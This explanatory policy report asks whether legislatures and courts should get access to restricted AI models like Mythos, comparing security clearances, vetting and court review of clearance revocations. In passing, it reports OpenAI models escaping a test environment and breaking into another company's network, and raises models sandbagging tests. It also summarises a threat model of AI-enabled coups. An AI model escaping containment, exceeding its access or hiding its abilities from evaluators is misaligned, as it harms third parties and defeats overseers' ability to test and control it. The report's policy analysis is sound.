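# Security clearances and protective orders as templates for overseers' access to restricted AI

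## Why might legislatures and courts need AI that the public cannot use?

Legislatures and courts check the work of governments and companies, which often requires them to see material that the public may not. Congressional committees read classified intelligence, for example, and judges in patent cases let one company's outside lawyers read a rival's source code. Over several decades both institutions have built controls for such material, including background checks on staff, court orders that bind whoever reads it, neutral experts and locked rooms. Since the spring of 2026 some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have kept their most capable models behind similar barriers, and the US government has claimed a say in who gets access. If overseers (legislatures, courts and the people who work for them) should be among the users, the older controls are the obvious place to look for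 terms of access.

### What restricted AI is

Restricted AI means a model, or a setting of a model, that its developer or a government withholds from the public because of what it can do. In the mildest form, anyone can buy access to the model but some of its abilities are restricted. Developers train public models to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a computer, and monitor for attempts to get around the refusals. The same model with less of that training will fulfill more requests. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought of how AI could help a few people seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar noted that employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" versions with few guardrails, while the public got more restricted ones some months later. Less-restricted access means using a model that has fewer refusals or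 stronger abilities than the public version.

A developer can also release a model to chosen partners first and to everyone else later or never, or it can keep the model in-house. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that companies were already running models internally for months before release, and that nothing then required them to disclose publicly what those models could do.

Staged release became a public matter in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to put it on general sale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company published a 244-page model card (a document describing a model's abilities and test results), its first for a model it was not offering commercially. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the access program, which gave the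 model early to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and other launch partners so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations. OpenAI chose a tiered release for its own hacking-capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

### How the government became a gatekeeper

At that point the developer was the gatekeeper, deciding who could use a restricted model. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, in effect a secret set of tests of a model's hacking ability, and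 to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The firm says a developer may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other "trusted partners" receive it. Trump had declined to sign an earlier version that allowed 90 days.

The scheme is voluntary. In a note to clients, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, WilmerHale stressed that the order creates no license and no government veto, and that developers still control when they release their models. Davis Wright Tremaine described developers and officials choosing the trusted partners together, while WilmerHale wrote that the government selects them. Under either reading, the executive branch has influence over the list. The two firms name federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals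 and community banks as recipients, but neither mentions a congressional committee or a court.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department invoked a seldom-used export-control power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees inside the United States, from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The fullest short account is an August 3 letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) explains that Fable, released to the public that same week, was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon had told the government that there might be a way around those safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide. Commerce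 allowed Mythos back for a defined set of trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

Mythos stayed closed to the public after the controls were lifted. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a later version, describes access to the intermediate Mythos 5.1 as still limited to a small set of vetted organizations. A would-be user therefore depends on both the developer, which picks the customers, and the executive branch, which has shown it can cut off access for all of them.

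### What Congress received

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that in April the two companies held separate classified briefings for House Homeland Security Committee staff, and that OpenAI said it had briefed several other House and Senate committees the same week. On May 13, Anthropic executives gave members of the Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of the company's Mythos model reasoning through software vulnerabilities. A committee aide quoted in Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) called it one of the first live demonstrations to Congress. Separately, the general who leads the NSA briefed the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

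A demonstration can convince a skeptical member that an ability is real, but the company chooses the task and runs the model, and the audience sees only what happens in that hour. The aide left the May session persuaded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models. That may well be right, but it is also the conclusion a vendor would want. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* also reported that the committee's senior Democrat, the Republican chairman of its cybersecurity subcommittee and that subcommittee's senior Democrat all missed the session, though staff were due to brief one of them. Committee Democrats asked for another briefing, this time classified.

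None of these accounts describes a legislator, an aide or a judge putting their own question to a restricted model. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported for NPR that by September Senate offices had chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorized to use any of the more advanced tools at the center of the regulatory debate. The Senate's own rules impose this restriction. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, summarized them as excluding software that can reach internal drives, email or shared folders by itself. That rules out agentic tools, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction. One such tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, is sold to the public. Senate staff therefore had access to less than an ordinary paying customer did, and no decision by Anthropic or the Commerce Department would have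 changed that.

### Checking what others say a model can do

An overseer's most direct reason to want access is to test claims. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, citing what the model could do, and the Commerce Department justified its directive by citing a danger it did not publicly explain. Anthropic disputed how serious Amazon's finding was. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what analysis officials had done before acting and whether Anthropic's system could do anything other AI tools could not.

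A committee with technical staff and access to the models could have worked on the second question itself by trying the reported bypass on Fable, putting the same requests to a competitor's model and comparing the answers. Access would not have helped with the first question, about what officials knew and when they knew it. That information is in the department's files, which a committee gets by requesting documents or issuing a subpoena.

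Testing a model well also takes skill. An aide who types in prompts for an afternoon may learn less than a careful reader of the model card, and Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought raised the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform on tests to hide its abilities from outsiders. Specialists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluate models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. For many purposes, a CAISI report would be better than anything a committee could produce, but it is a poor substitute for the committee's own testing when the question is whether Commerce acted reasonably, because CAISI is part of Commerce.

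Courts seem to have a stronger need for restricted AI at trial than when they review government decisions. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Secretary ordered Anthropic declared a supply-chain risk, and the President told every federal agency to stop using its products. An editor's note in Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* reported that a judge found these actions "arbitrary and capricious," a phrase courts use for government action without adequate reasons. In such cases judges normally review the agency's record and run no tests themselves, so a judge would more likely want an expert's explanation of the record than access to the model. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. At trial, a defense expert might have to run the model in question to learn whether it could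 have done what the prosecution alleges.

### Keeping up with the body under oversight

Another argument is that overseers need AI as capable as the agencies use. If an agency can analyze a million documents overnight and its oversight committee cannot, the committee will fall behind however good its legal powers are. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post written after the June executive order, says that under the order parts of the executive branch now stand to get frontier models up to 30 days before the other trusted partners, while legislatures "often lack access and capacity." In March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, help the Congressional Research Service analyze legislative data. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian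 Says* (2026) quotes the acting Librarian telling a House subcommittee that without such a platform, "we will be left behind, as will Congress."

This argument is weaker for restricted models in particular, because the executive branch was not uniformly ahead. The NSA had Mythos, and the Defense Department said it was using the model too. But in June Defense One described chief information officers at other agencies as frustrated that they could not get the model or any guidance on it, and CISA, the civilian agency charged with defending federal networks, reportedly lacked full access in May. A committee overseeing the NSA was at a real disadvantage, but one overseeing a typical civilian department probably was not, at least as far as Mythos was concerned.

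Most oversight also does not require finding holes in software, the ability that led to Mythos being restricted. Congressional aides already use public chatbots to sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reported in August. The obstacles they face are mostly within Congress. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* described a House policy that generally permits AI for matters that do not involve sensitive information, which excludes much of the material in a serious investigation. A trainer of congressional staff told the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) that many had fallen behind because they never had time to learn a new tool. Money, training and sensible internal rules would do more to close this gap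 than access to Mythos would.

That could change. Mythos Preview outperformed Anthropic's best earlier public model broadly, not only at hacking. If developers withhold generally better models because of one dangerous capability, those with access will also have better tools for analysis, and the parity argument will be much stronger.

### Doing work that public models refuse

The senators' August letter contains the best example of refusals getting in the way of legitimate work. In July, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the company's models escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. According to the senators, refusals by US frontier models made it hard for the victim to use them for digital forensics and incident response, so it had to rely on a Chinese model to investigate.

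An investigator reconstructing a break-in has to read malicious code, work out which flaw it exploited and often reproduce the attack. Requests for help with this work look much like an attacker's, so a model trained to refuse help with hacking may refuse them. Davidson and his co-authors observed in 2025 that defensive and offensive uses of these abilities can be hard to tell apart, since defenders must find a vulnerability before they can patch it. A committee investigating a breach at a federal agency, or a court-appointed expert examining seized malware, would presumably run into the same refusals.

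"Presumably" is needed there because the evidence is a single sentence about a company. The senators did not name the firm or the Chinese model, or describe the requests that US models refused. They told the story to argue that unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese suppliers. Their nine questions to the administration cover standards, legal authority, appeals and the role of independent experts, but not access for Congress.

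The example suggests that an overseer may not need the most powerful model. For forensic work, a public model with some of its refusals relaxed for a verified user might be enough, and a developer can grant that more easily and at lower risk. Without such access, a committee could turn to a Chinese model, as the victim did, but its evidence about the security of US networks would then depend on a tool that the same senators warn may carry risks of censorship and espionage.

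### The danger of a single holder

These reasons treat access as a convenience for people with a job to do. In a 2025 Forethought study, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue more ambitiously that sharing access is a safeguard against the seizure of power. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Rival groups could keep each other in check if everyone had such systems, but they expect access to be concentrated, for two reasons. First, the number of leading AI projects may shrink as costs rise, AI speeds up its own development and governments centralize the work. Second, access may narrow inside each project, because security rules will bind ordinary employees while a chief executive or head of state can demand an exemption, and because automation will remove many of the researchers who now need the models for their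 work. A handful of people could end up with abilities that nobody else has, and could conceal how strong those abilities are.

They propose that no dangerous ability should have a single holder. If making an ability public would be unsafe, they would share it with auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and have several parties monitor its use. They say strategic planning abilities should go to many groups, including representatives of all political parties. Military abilities should not spread widely, though several government bodies should oversee them. Hacking abilities should at first go only to the people who secure critical systems.

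This last recommendation matters for the events of 2026 because the dispute was over hacking ability. Under the paper's scheme, Anthropic's choice of infrastructure companies as its first partners looks about right, and legislators would not be among the first to get access. The argument is also explicitly about systems far beyond those of April 2025, and Mythos, as its users described it, was a very good finder of software flaws, far short of an army of superhuman strategists. Still, the paper predicted that developers would probably keep advanced hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons, and within a year one did. The case for giving a legislature access to a restricted model becomes stronger as the model becomes more generally capable, and such arrangements take years to set up.

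The main objection is that every new user adds a chance of misuse, theft or carelessness. This risk depends on how many people have access and how closely they are watched. Davidson and his colleagues accept this and weigh the danger of a coup against the danger that an ability spreads to terrorists or hostile states. Officials took the second danger seriously in 2026. Duncan reported that before the June directive they had considered export controls because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company, and that they held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access. If one company's access could nearly lead to export controls, a legislature with hundreds of members and thousands of aides, all of interest to foreign intelligence services, would not get accounts for everyone. But compared with the 150 or so organizations that Anthropic added to Glasswing, a few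 named specialists working under supervision would increase the risk only slightly.

Dependence on the agency being overseen seems the harder problem. Suppose a committee had been using Mythos in June to examine the Commerce Department's handling of AI. On June 12, the department's order would have cut the committee off from its main tool within hours, and the committee would have regained access when the department agreed.

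### Four existing arrangements

Overseers who handle ordinary secrets have long had the same two worries, that the reader will leak and that the gatekeeper will abuse its position. They have four main ways of addressing these worries. A security clearance is a finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to receive classified information up to a given level. A protective order is a court order that lets the parties to a case see confidential material and limits who may see it and for what use. A special master is a neutral person whom a court appoints to carry out or supervise a defined task, such as examining material that neither side trusts the other to handle. In a secure review room, people may examine protected material but may not freely copy it or take it away.

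## How do security clearances for congressional staff work?

House Homeland Security staff would normally have needed security clearances to attend the classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave them in April 2026. Executive agencies grant clearances at three levels. Information is Confidential if its release would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave." Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which describes or comes from sensitive intelligence sources and methods, requires a further approval. A Top Secret clearance with that approval is called TS/SCI.

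### From request to first document

Each representative or senator decides which positions in their personal office need a clearance, and committee chairs decide for committee staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), the employer then writes to the House Sergeant at Arms or the Office of Senate Security.

*A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the next steps. A House applicant has 30 days to complete the forms and must meet with the Sergeant at Arms. In the Senate, the security office files the application with the appropriate executive agency. That agency arranges a background investigation and then decides from the findings whether the aide is eligible, a step called adjudication. The Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence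 and Security Agency reports that it makes 85 percent of these decisions across the government (DCSA 2025). If the clearance is denied, the Sergeant at Arms can help a House aide with an appeal but cannot file it.

Investigators look for signs that a person is dishonest, careless or open to pressure. Cleared Pathway's *How long does a security clearance take*, an advice page for applicants, lists foreign contacts, financial problems, a criminal record and gaps in employment among the things that prolong a case. Errors on the application form also cause delays.

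Aides who pass must sign a nondisclosure agreement and attend a security briefing before they may read anything classified. They then attend refresher briefings every year. In the House, an aide who changes jobs cannot use the clearance until someone determines that the new job also needs one.

Even an aide with a clearance has no right to any particular document. Under the need-to-know rule, someone must still decide, by item or by category, that the aide needs the information for a task. According to POGO, congressional rules leave that decision to the relevant congressional office, while the executive branch reserves it for the agency that produced the information. The agency has the practical advantage because it holds the document. Reformers have mostly not challenged this. For example, an amendment that Senator Chris Murphy offered and then withdrew, which POGO reprints in an appendix,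 would have widened SCI access for senators' aides but expressly left agencies' need-to-know decisions alone.

### Why members need no clearance

Members of Congress do not undergo a background investigation. Their constitutional office entitles them to classified information, and requiring them to pass one would let executive agencies screen the people who oversee them.

Since 1995, the House has required every member, officer and employee to swear, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose classified information except as the House authorizes. They may not see such information until they have taken the oath. The Senate does not require senators to take an oath of this kind, and a 1993 attempt to impose one on members of both chambers failed. Senate aides with clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement, and staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee also swear to follow the Senate's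 rules.

Taking an oath does not show whether a person has foreign debts or can recognize an approach from a foreign intelligence service. congress.wiki's *STOP Resolution* (2026) summarizes a proposal from Representative Pat Fallon that would require House members with access to classified information to complete counterintelligence training in every Congress or lose that access. He introduced it in April 2026, and the summary records no progress since.

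A member's entitlement to classified information does not cover every file. A representative who wants to read material held by the House Intelligence Committee must ask its chair, who consults the senior member from the other party. The committee can refuse, give a briefing instead, or show some or all of the material, and it decides whether the representative may take notes or bring a cleared aide. The executive branch can ask for tighter limits under the committee's rules. The House Armed Services Committee is more open. Its rules grant access to any member of the House who asks, and to cleared staff with a need to know. For the most sensitive intelligence activities, the executive branch may notify only a few congressional leaders.

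### How many aides can have one

A House member may have at most two cleared aides in the personal office. Neither aide may have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) or work on an interim clearance, a temporary approval that lets someone start before the background investigation ends. The 435 voting members can therefore have at most 870 cleared personal aides in total.

The House restricts staff clearances further, according to the Congressional Research Service. An aide who splits time between a committee and a member's office counts as personal staff, and so cannot hold SCI. The House also processes no new requests from a retiring member's office in the member's last year. The American Governance Institute, an advocacy group, reports in its *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) that some personal aides already hold TS/SCI clearances through the military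 reserve, and that the House does not let them use those clearances for their congressional work.

Senators also get two cleared aides each, plus a cleared system administrator and one fellow or detailee on loan from the executive branch who holds a clearance there. A senator on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or either of two Appropriations subcommittees gets one more cleared aide. The party leaders can waive these limits.

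The larger difference is in access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). In November 2021, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that every senator could choose one personal aide to apply for a TS/SCI clearance. The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021) reported that this was in addition to the existing allocations. The Congressional Research Service paper relies on a Senate manual last revised in November 2020 and does not cover the change, but in March 2026 AGI described it as current practice.

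Before that change, many Senate staff had clearances, but they were concentrated in a few places. POGO counted 637 Senate staff with active clearances in April 2019, 284 of them at TS/SCI. Yet according to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*, only 37 senators had access to an aide with SCI clearance, because those aides worked for the national security committees. No comparable count is public for the House.

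Committee aides in both chambers can hold clearances for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Chairs have a good deal of power because every request for a committee clearance must come from them. The Intercept's *House intel panel pushes for staff access to classified information* (2016) reported that members of the House Intelligence Committee relied on staff hired by the chair and the senior minority member. Since 2004, each member of the Senate Intelligence Committee has chosen one committee aide of their own.

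This could soon affect AI oversight. The June 2026 executive order told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. If those agencies treat the results as SCI, a House member might be allowed to read them, but nobody in the member's own office could help interpret them. The member would have to rely on committee staff who answer to someone else.

### How long the process takes

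In 2019, House appropriators asked the Sergeant at Arms to report how long staff clearances take. The office produced the report but marked it as controlled information, which limits its release. AGI writes that congressional staff can wait a year or more, and Roll Call's *In wake of Pentagon leak, ‘antiquated’ staff clearance system* (2023) mentioned waits of years in some cases.

Figures for other applicants are better, though they measure different things. ClearanceJobs' *Customer experience takes central stage in security clearance reform* (2026) reported official averages of 109 days for a decision on moderate-risk cases, the category that includes Secret clearances, and 220 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret. Later in the year ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported longer times for defense contractors:

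| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the executive body in charge of reforming the system, gives investigation times for the spring of 2026 of 40 days for moderate-risk cases and 60 for high-risk cases, excluding the slowest tenth. The contractor figures are much longer, but they average all cases and include the wait for a decision, so they are closer to what an applicant experiences. The contractor figures cannot be compared directly with older published figures, which often covered only the fastest cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has warned that the government's data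 on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight.

Even the contractor average is slow compared with the pace of AI policy. If a House member had requested a Top Secret clearance for an aide on June 12, 2026, the day the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, and the process took 243 days, the decision would arrive in February 2027, more than seven months after Commerce lifted its controls. A member who made the request on the first day of a new Congress would wait a third of the two-year term for a decision.

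Executive agencies ease the problem by letting people start work on a preliminary decision while the full investigation continues. About 80 percent of the workers they vet start this way, according to incomplete agency data. The House does not allow this for clearances, and in 2020 POGO reported that the Senate did not either. A committee that expects to need cleared technical staff for an AI inquiry therefore has to start the clearance process well before it knows what the inquiry will be about.

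### What vetting achieves

Most House aides without a security clearance can be hired without any background check. Roll Call's *Background checks should be mandatory for Hill staff, Cammack says* (2026) reported in September that members decide whether to run criminal background checks on the people they hire. Representative Kat Cammack's proposal to make the checks mandatory, and to have new hires disclose recent payments from foreign governments, had not advanced in more than a year. The Committee on House Administration's *Shared Employee Manual* (2025) does require background checks for aides who work for three or more offices at once. This matters for restricted AI because a commercial model such as Mythos is not classified, so no clearance rule would automatically apply to an aide who used it.

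Background investigations miss some people. ABA Journal's *'Very obsolete' security clearance procedures let Manning and Snowden get by* recounted a television investigation that found warning signs in the records of both Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who had clearances when they took the material they later disclosed. Manning reportedly left a mental-health issue off the application form. Jack Teixeira, arrested in April 2023 over classified documents posted online, held a TS/SCI clearance at 21. Since the early 2020s, executive agencies have supplemented the original investigation with continuous vetting, which runs automated record checks on people who already hold clearances. These checks find problems that nobody had reported, but they are less likely to detect someone with clean finances and no arrests who decides to disclose information they think the public should have.

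James Wolfe was director of security at the Senate Intelligence Committee for more than 28 years and was responsible for the classified material that agencies sent to the committee. In April 2017 the FBI began investigating classified information that had appeared in a news article, and that December its agents asked Wolfe about his contacts with reporters. He pleaded guilty in October 2018 to lying to the agents, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge*. He admitted to giving one reporter non-public information about a witness the committee had subpoenaed, and to lying about his contacts with three others, including one with a byline on the article. The judge sentenced him to two months in prison and a $7,500 fine. Prosecutors had wanted two years, according to Courthouse News' *Senator Staffer Gets 2 Months for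 Lying to FBI*.

Wolfe was convicted of making a false statement, and the information he admitted passing on was unclassified, though people often describe the case as a leak of classified information. His clearance and decades of trusted service did not stop him from dealing covertly with reporters while he was in charge of a committee's secrets. The case is weak evidence about how often cleared congressional staff disclose classified material.

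A much wider search produced no leaker at all. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice’s Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024) examined four investigations that the department opened in 2017 into leaks to CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post. In two of them, prosecutors demanded phone and email records for two members of Congress and 43 people who had been congressional staff when the articles appeared. The demands covered mostly records of who had contacted whom. The 43 were almost evenly split between the parties, and most came under suspicion because an article appeared soon after they had access to the information in it. The department charged nobody with leaking and closed all four cases. Investigators also searched the email of one former senior committee aide, then concluded that the aide was probably not the source.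 (Wolfe's prosecution grew out of a separate investigation and is not in these totals.)

This does not prove that congressional staff do not leak. The sources may have worked in the executive branch, or the investigators may have missed them. Prosecutions cannot give a leak rate either, because most leaks are never prosecuted. One conviction among the 637 Senate staff who held clearances in 2019 is 0.16 percent, but that figure means very little because the conviction was for lying and the staff turned over many times during Wolfe's career. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013) summarized a scholar's argument that leak laws go largely unenforced partly because senior officials find leaks useful.

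A researcher measuring the effect of vetting would need to know how often similar people leak without it, but no agency will give secrets to an unvetted group to find out. The number of rejected applicants is also mostly hidden, because a 2019 law ended public reporting on the results of executive branch adjudications. Investigations probably exclude some people with serious debts or undisclosed foreign ties, and the prospect of an investigation probably discourages others from applying. Nobody outside the government, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say how large either effect is.

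Records of who had access to classified material may be as useful as the background investigation for a clearance. When the Senate Intelligence Committee shares classified material with other senators, its security director must keep a written record of what each recipient was given. Investigators in the 2017 cases used similar knowledge of who had access to build their list of suspects. Such records cannot prevent a leak, and they did not identify a leaker in those cases, but without them investigators would struggle to narrow down the suspects.

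### Investigating and punishing a breach

Each chamber first handles security violations by its own staff. In the House, the Sergeant at Arms investigates, and the aide's employer, a member or committee chair, usually decides the penalty. It can range from a written reprimand to loss of the clearance and dismissal. In the Senate, the Office of Senate Security investigates. For an unintentional violation, it recommends a similar penalty to the employer or refers the case to the Senate's ethics committee. For an intentional one, it may refer the case to the ethics committee, the Justice Department or both. Leaving the penalty to the employer is a weakness when the aide leaked on the employer's behalf.

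Members of Congress do not hold security clearances, so they cannot lose one for disclosing intelligence information. The ethics committees of both chambers can investigate members for such disclosures, and the House committee reports to the full House on any allegation it substantiates.

A criminal leak case usually starts when the agency that owns the information sends a report to the Justice Department's National Security Division, which can refer the matter to the FBI. The executive branch is then investigating its own overseers. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found no political motive among the career prosecutors in the 2017 cases, but it warned that demanding aides' records merely because an article followed soon after a briefing could chill oversight. Until 2023, prosecutors could demand those records without a supervisor's approval. The department tightened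 its rules that year and again in September 2024, and prosecutors must now alert its leadership before they seek such records. Agencies can also revoke an aide's clearance without a criminal case, and that power is open to abuse.

### More cleared aides, or fewer?

The House limits come from an informal deal. In 1978 CIA director Stansfield Turner wrote to Speaker Tip O'Neill about the "proliferation of highly sensitive intelligence" and proposed a review of who needed clearances in both branches. O'Neill agreed that wider access meant greater risk. At the time, 431 congressional staff, including those in support agencies such as the Government Accountability Office, had access to compartmented material. The executive branch did not show the same restraint. According to POGO's account of the official figures, about 1.19 million people held Top Secret clearances and had access to classified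 information by 2017.

POGO argues for more cleared aides because members rely on staff to read and condense large amounts of material, and a member without a suitably cleared aide must do that alone. According to Issue One's *Senate increases access to sensitive information*, the volume of TS/SCI information tripled between 2007 and 2017. POGO also points out that this information now covers cyber threats and election security, which go well beyond the traditional business of the intelligence committees. AGI proposes letting one aide in each House member's office apply for TS/SCI clearance. This would cost little because, as AGI notes, the background investigation is the same as for Top Secret.

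Opponents of clearing more staff argue that each additional reader might leak or be recruited by a foreign service. After Teixeira's arrest, Michael Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told Roll Call that he expected access to shrink. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, did not dismiss more clearances but also wanted to start reducing the number of people with access. The House has more members than the Senate and shorter terms. Clearing one aide per member would spread the most sensitive material across more than 400 offices, each of which hires in its own way and has quick staff turnover.

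The Teixeira case is weak support for this argument, because he did not work for Congress and the limits on House staff could not have stopped him. One aide for each of the 435 House members would also amount to less than 0.04 percent of the people who had Top Secret access in 2017. Even a small number of aides could pose a risk, since they might see intelligence from many agencies and have political reasons to share it. But security concerns are a better reason to choose those aides carefully than to exclude all of them. Turner told Roll Call that compartmented access should go to aides who serve "a member who has a national security portfolio." Members of his own committee plainly have one, and its Democrats asked in 2016 for a single cleared aide each, but House rules still bar their personal staff from SCI.

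## What happens when the executive decides who may oversee it?

An executive agency decides whether a congressional aide gets a clearance, and it can refuse, take a year to decide, or withdraw the clearance later. A committee investigating that agency can therefore lose the one aide who understands the subject because of the agency's own decision. Courts have mostly been unwilling to help people who lose clearances, largely because of Department of the Navy v. Egan, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a laborer at a Navy base.

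### Egan and the limits of review

Thomas Egan lost his job at the Trident Naval Refit Facility in Bremerton, Washington, when the Navy denied him a clearance that the job required. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Blackmun (1988) wrote for the Court that the board could not review whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. It could check, for example, whether the Navy had actually denied it and whether a transfer to a nonsensitive job was feasible.

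The Court reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about what someone might do, which an outside body without expertise cannot sensibly second-guess. The board's standard of proof was also unsuited to clearance decisions. An agency defending a dismissal had to show that its case was more likely true than not, whereas it may grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security. An agency that thought an applicant was probably safe but had real doubts would have to refuse the clearance, and would then lose before the board.

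*Egan* decided only what Congress meant in a civil service statute. But the opinion also discussed the president's constitutional powers, and Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, complained that executive officials cite it to claim broad and even unchecked authority over classified information. In the same passage, however, Blackmun wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on national security decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that Congress has legislated on clearances, so the president's power over them is not exclusive.

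Four months after Egan, the Court ruled in Webster v. Doe that a CIA employee fired after disclosing that he was gay could argue that the firing violated the Constitution, though he could not challenge the director's judgment under ordinary administrative law. Clearance holders have since made a similar argument, that even if a judge cannot determine whether a person is trustworthy, the judge can determine whether an agency punished that person for their speech or religion. Goldberg, in *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, found that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which handles many of these disputes, had never entertained such a challenge, though several of its judges seemed open to one.

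### The revocations of 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's emails. He later ended access to classified information for former President Biden and the retired general Mark Milley, according to Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025). Revocation often had little practical effect on people who had left government. Michigan Public (2025) reported that many of those on a later list had not held active clearances for years.

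Lawyers cannot represent some clients without a security clearance. In orders against four law firms (Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey), Trump sought to suspend their attorneys' clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and make government contractors disclose any dealings with the firms. Howell (2025) wrote in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that no president had ever issued orders like this against a law firm. All four firms won in the trial courts.

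The clearances were the hardest part of those cases. At first, the judge in WilmerHale's case blocked other parts of the order, which he thought probably violated the First Amendment, but let the clearance suspensions stand because he believed he could do nothing about them. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* recounts that he relied on a recent appeals court decision, Lee v. Garland, for the view that clearances belong to the executive branch. WilmerHale later got a permanent injunction.

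Mark Zaid's case is the clearest test. Zaid, a national security lawyer, has represented federal employees, contractors and whistleblowers for more than three decades, often in matters involving classified information. In March 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced on social media that she had revoked his clearance. On March 22 Trump named him and 14 others in a memorandum declaring that their access was "no longer in the national interest." Zaid received no individual review, and he sued in May.

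On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government not to apply the memorandum to Zaid while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali accepted that under Egan courts may not second-guess a prediction about national security, but held that they may ask whether the government used an unconstitutional procedure to revoke a clearance. He found that Zaid was likely to show that the government had retaliated against him for representing clients it disliked, and that it had denied him due process by damaging his reputation and shutting him out of his profession without a hearing. The revocation also interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

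This is a real but limited opening. The government said it would obey the injunction, but Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reported that the government left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons. The order took effect on January 13, 2026, 297 days after the memorandum. A congressional aide who won just as quickly would still be without a clearance for about two-fifths of a two-year Congress.

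The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard arguments in the Zaid and law-firm cases on May 14, 2026. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek 2026) reported that the government's lawyer told the judges that courts cannot review a president's revocation of a clearance, whatever the reason, even if it is the holder's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* expected a ruling within weeks, though the Clearinghouse still listed Zaid's case as ongoing that summer. If the appeals court accepts the government's position, a president could revoke the clearance of every aide on a committee investigating him, and no court could review the decision.

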